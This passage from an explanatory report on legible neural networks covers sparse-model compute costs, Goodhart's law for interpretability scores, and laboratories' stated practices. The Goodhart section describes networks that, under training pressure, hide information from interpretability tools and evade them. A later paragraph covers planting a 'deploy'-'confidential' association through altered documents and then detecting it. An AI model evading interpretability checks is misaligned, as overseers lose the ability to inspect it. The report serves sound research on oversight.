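| 0.5 billion | −1.5% | +17.0% | 40.4%, 40.4% |
| 1 billion | +7.1% | +18.1% | 44.6%, 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | +11.6% | +18.8% | 46.4%, 46.2% |
| 2 billion | +21.9% | +20.5% | 49.1%, 48.8% |

The largest training speedup came partly from processing more text at once. The study calls the rise in loss negligible, reporting that it stayed within 2 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the recommended penalty and at slightly higher ones. But making up a full 2 percent rise would take 1.4 times the compute, which is more than the faster training saves, although the model would still take less compute to run.

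These speedups suggest that a Sparse Transformer could be practical at larger sizes, since it also has few active neurons. They don't help much with sparse weights, and they don't show that the L1 penalty made any neuron easier to interpret.

The ParityTransformer computes its directions, so the chip doesn't have to load them from memory. At 1.3 billion parameters, it took 1.22 times as long per training token as an ordinary model, while a version with a learned dictionary took 3.15 times as long.

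### When the measure improves and understanding doesn't

Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe several ways this can happen. The simplest requires only selection. Suppose a legibility score is

M = U + E

where U is how understandable the network really is and E is everything else that affects the score, such as clues that let a scorer guess correctly. If U and E are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then a network that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point more understandable. A developer who tries many training setups and keeps the one with the highest score will therefore overestimate the improvement.

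Training on the score directly is riskier. Gradient descent doesn't distinguish between U and E, so it raises whichever one hurts prediction less. If moving information to a place the score doesn't cover would improve the score, training may move it there.

This can happen even when no score appears in the loss, as with SoLU, whose neurons looked cleaner while other features remained in weak activations. Barez and colleagues take the SoLU result as a sign that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress information elsewhere. The way researchers search can cause a similar problem. In the pruning search, searching hard for small circuits also produced circuits that the full model didn't use.

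Improving a network on one reasonable measure of legibility can also make it worse on another. A circuit is easier to explain if it is small and if each node needs only two values. With the total size of the model fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made Gao's circuits smaller, but they generally worked less well when each node was limited to two values. The results were noisy, but a developer who looked only at circuit size could end up with fewer nodes that are each harder to explain.

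Barez and colleagues see a similar problem in how the field evaluates explanations. Researchers often show that an explanation is easy to understand but pay less attention to whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations over correct ones.

Researchers have debated this most sharply over proposals, such as Goodfire's, to use interpretability tools during training. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a 2026 forum discussion, discusses whether such training would teach models to evade the tools. One participant describes Goodfire's method as splitting each training update into meaningful components and choosing which to apply. Another replies that this would be safe only if researchers could correctly interpret every component, since otherwise the training pressure would shift to the ones they don't understand.

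This argument has less force against a training method whose requirements the network can't easily meet without becoming simpler. A network can raise an automated interpretability score in many ways that leave its computation just as tangled. But it can't use a connection whose weight is exactly zero, and a later step can't amplify an activity that TopK has set to zero. Hard limits on connections and activity are therefore safer targets than scores, although they don't guarantee clear meanings. Some nodes in Gao's circuits still carry information in the exact strength of their activity, or share a concept with nodes that also do other work.

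It also helps to check the result with a measure that neither training nor the choice of setup has optimized. For weight-sparse models, the tests of individual weights provide such a check because they don't depend on circuit size. Gao's correct predictions about which long lists would confuse the model provide another. Barez and colleagues recommend checking five properties together, including whether an explanation is complete, stable across training runs and useful to people. A network is less likely to pass all five checks by accident, but developers would still have to keep some tests out of their selection process.

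### Cheaper ways to use legible models

A legible model could be useful without replacing the most capable ones. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3 and use it to learn how such models work in general. If sparse and dense models develop similar circuits, researchers would know what to look for in larger models. Gao's sparse models predicted largely the same tokens poorly as dense models did. The agreement was about as close as between dense models trained from different random starts. This is some evidence of similar circuits, but it is indirect, because models can do poorly on the same tokens and still use different circuits.

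This plan would be expensive as well. At the current multipliers, matching an ordinary model trained with 10²³ operations would take 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

A developer could reduce the compute needed further by explaining only one behaviour. Gao and colleagues propose connecting a sparse model to a leading dense one and training the sparse model only on text related to an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They think this could help support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sparse model should need much less compute because it wouldn't need the dense model's general knowledge. However, its explanations would be only as good as the bridges between the two models, and researchers have tested those on just two simple edits.

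A legible model can also take less work to interpret than an ordinary one. To study an ordinary model with SAEs, a developer may have to train one for every layer, while the ParityTransformer already has a sparse code in each. Mack and colleagues trained a small ParityTransformer to associate "deploy" with "confidential", then used its features to search for the documents responsible. They mixed 100 altered documents with 12,800 normal ones. The built-in features did about as well as SAE features without the extra training, though neither set found the altered documents very accurately.

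### What laboratories say about their own models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that larger models with sparser weights could be both more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues, who did the work, think it unlikely that anyone will ever pretrain frontier models directly with weight sparsity. They suggest avoiding the expense by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or by finding cheaper training techniques that developers could more easily use in production.

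That rules out one expensive method, but OpenAI may still consider legibility when making cheaper choices, such as activation functions or weight decay. Anthropic's researchers tried SoLU to make neurons more readable, but the SoLU paper doesn't show that Anthropic uses the design in its products. Neither company says in these publications that it chose a released model's training setup for legibility. Developers of the leading closed models publish few details of their training, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether any of them had done so.
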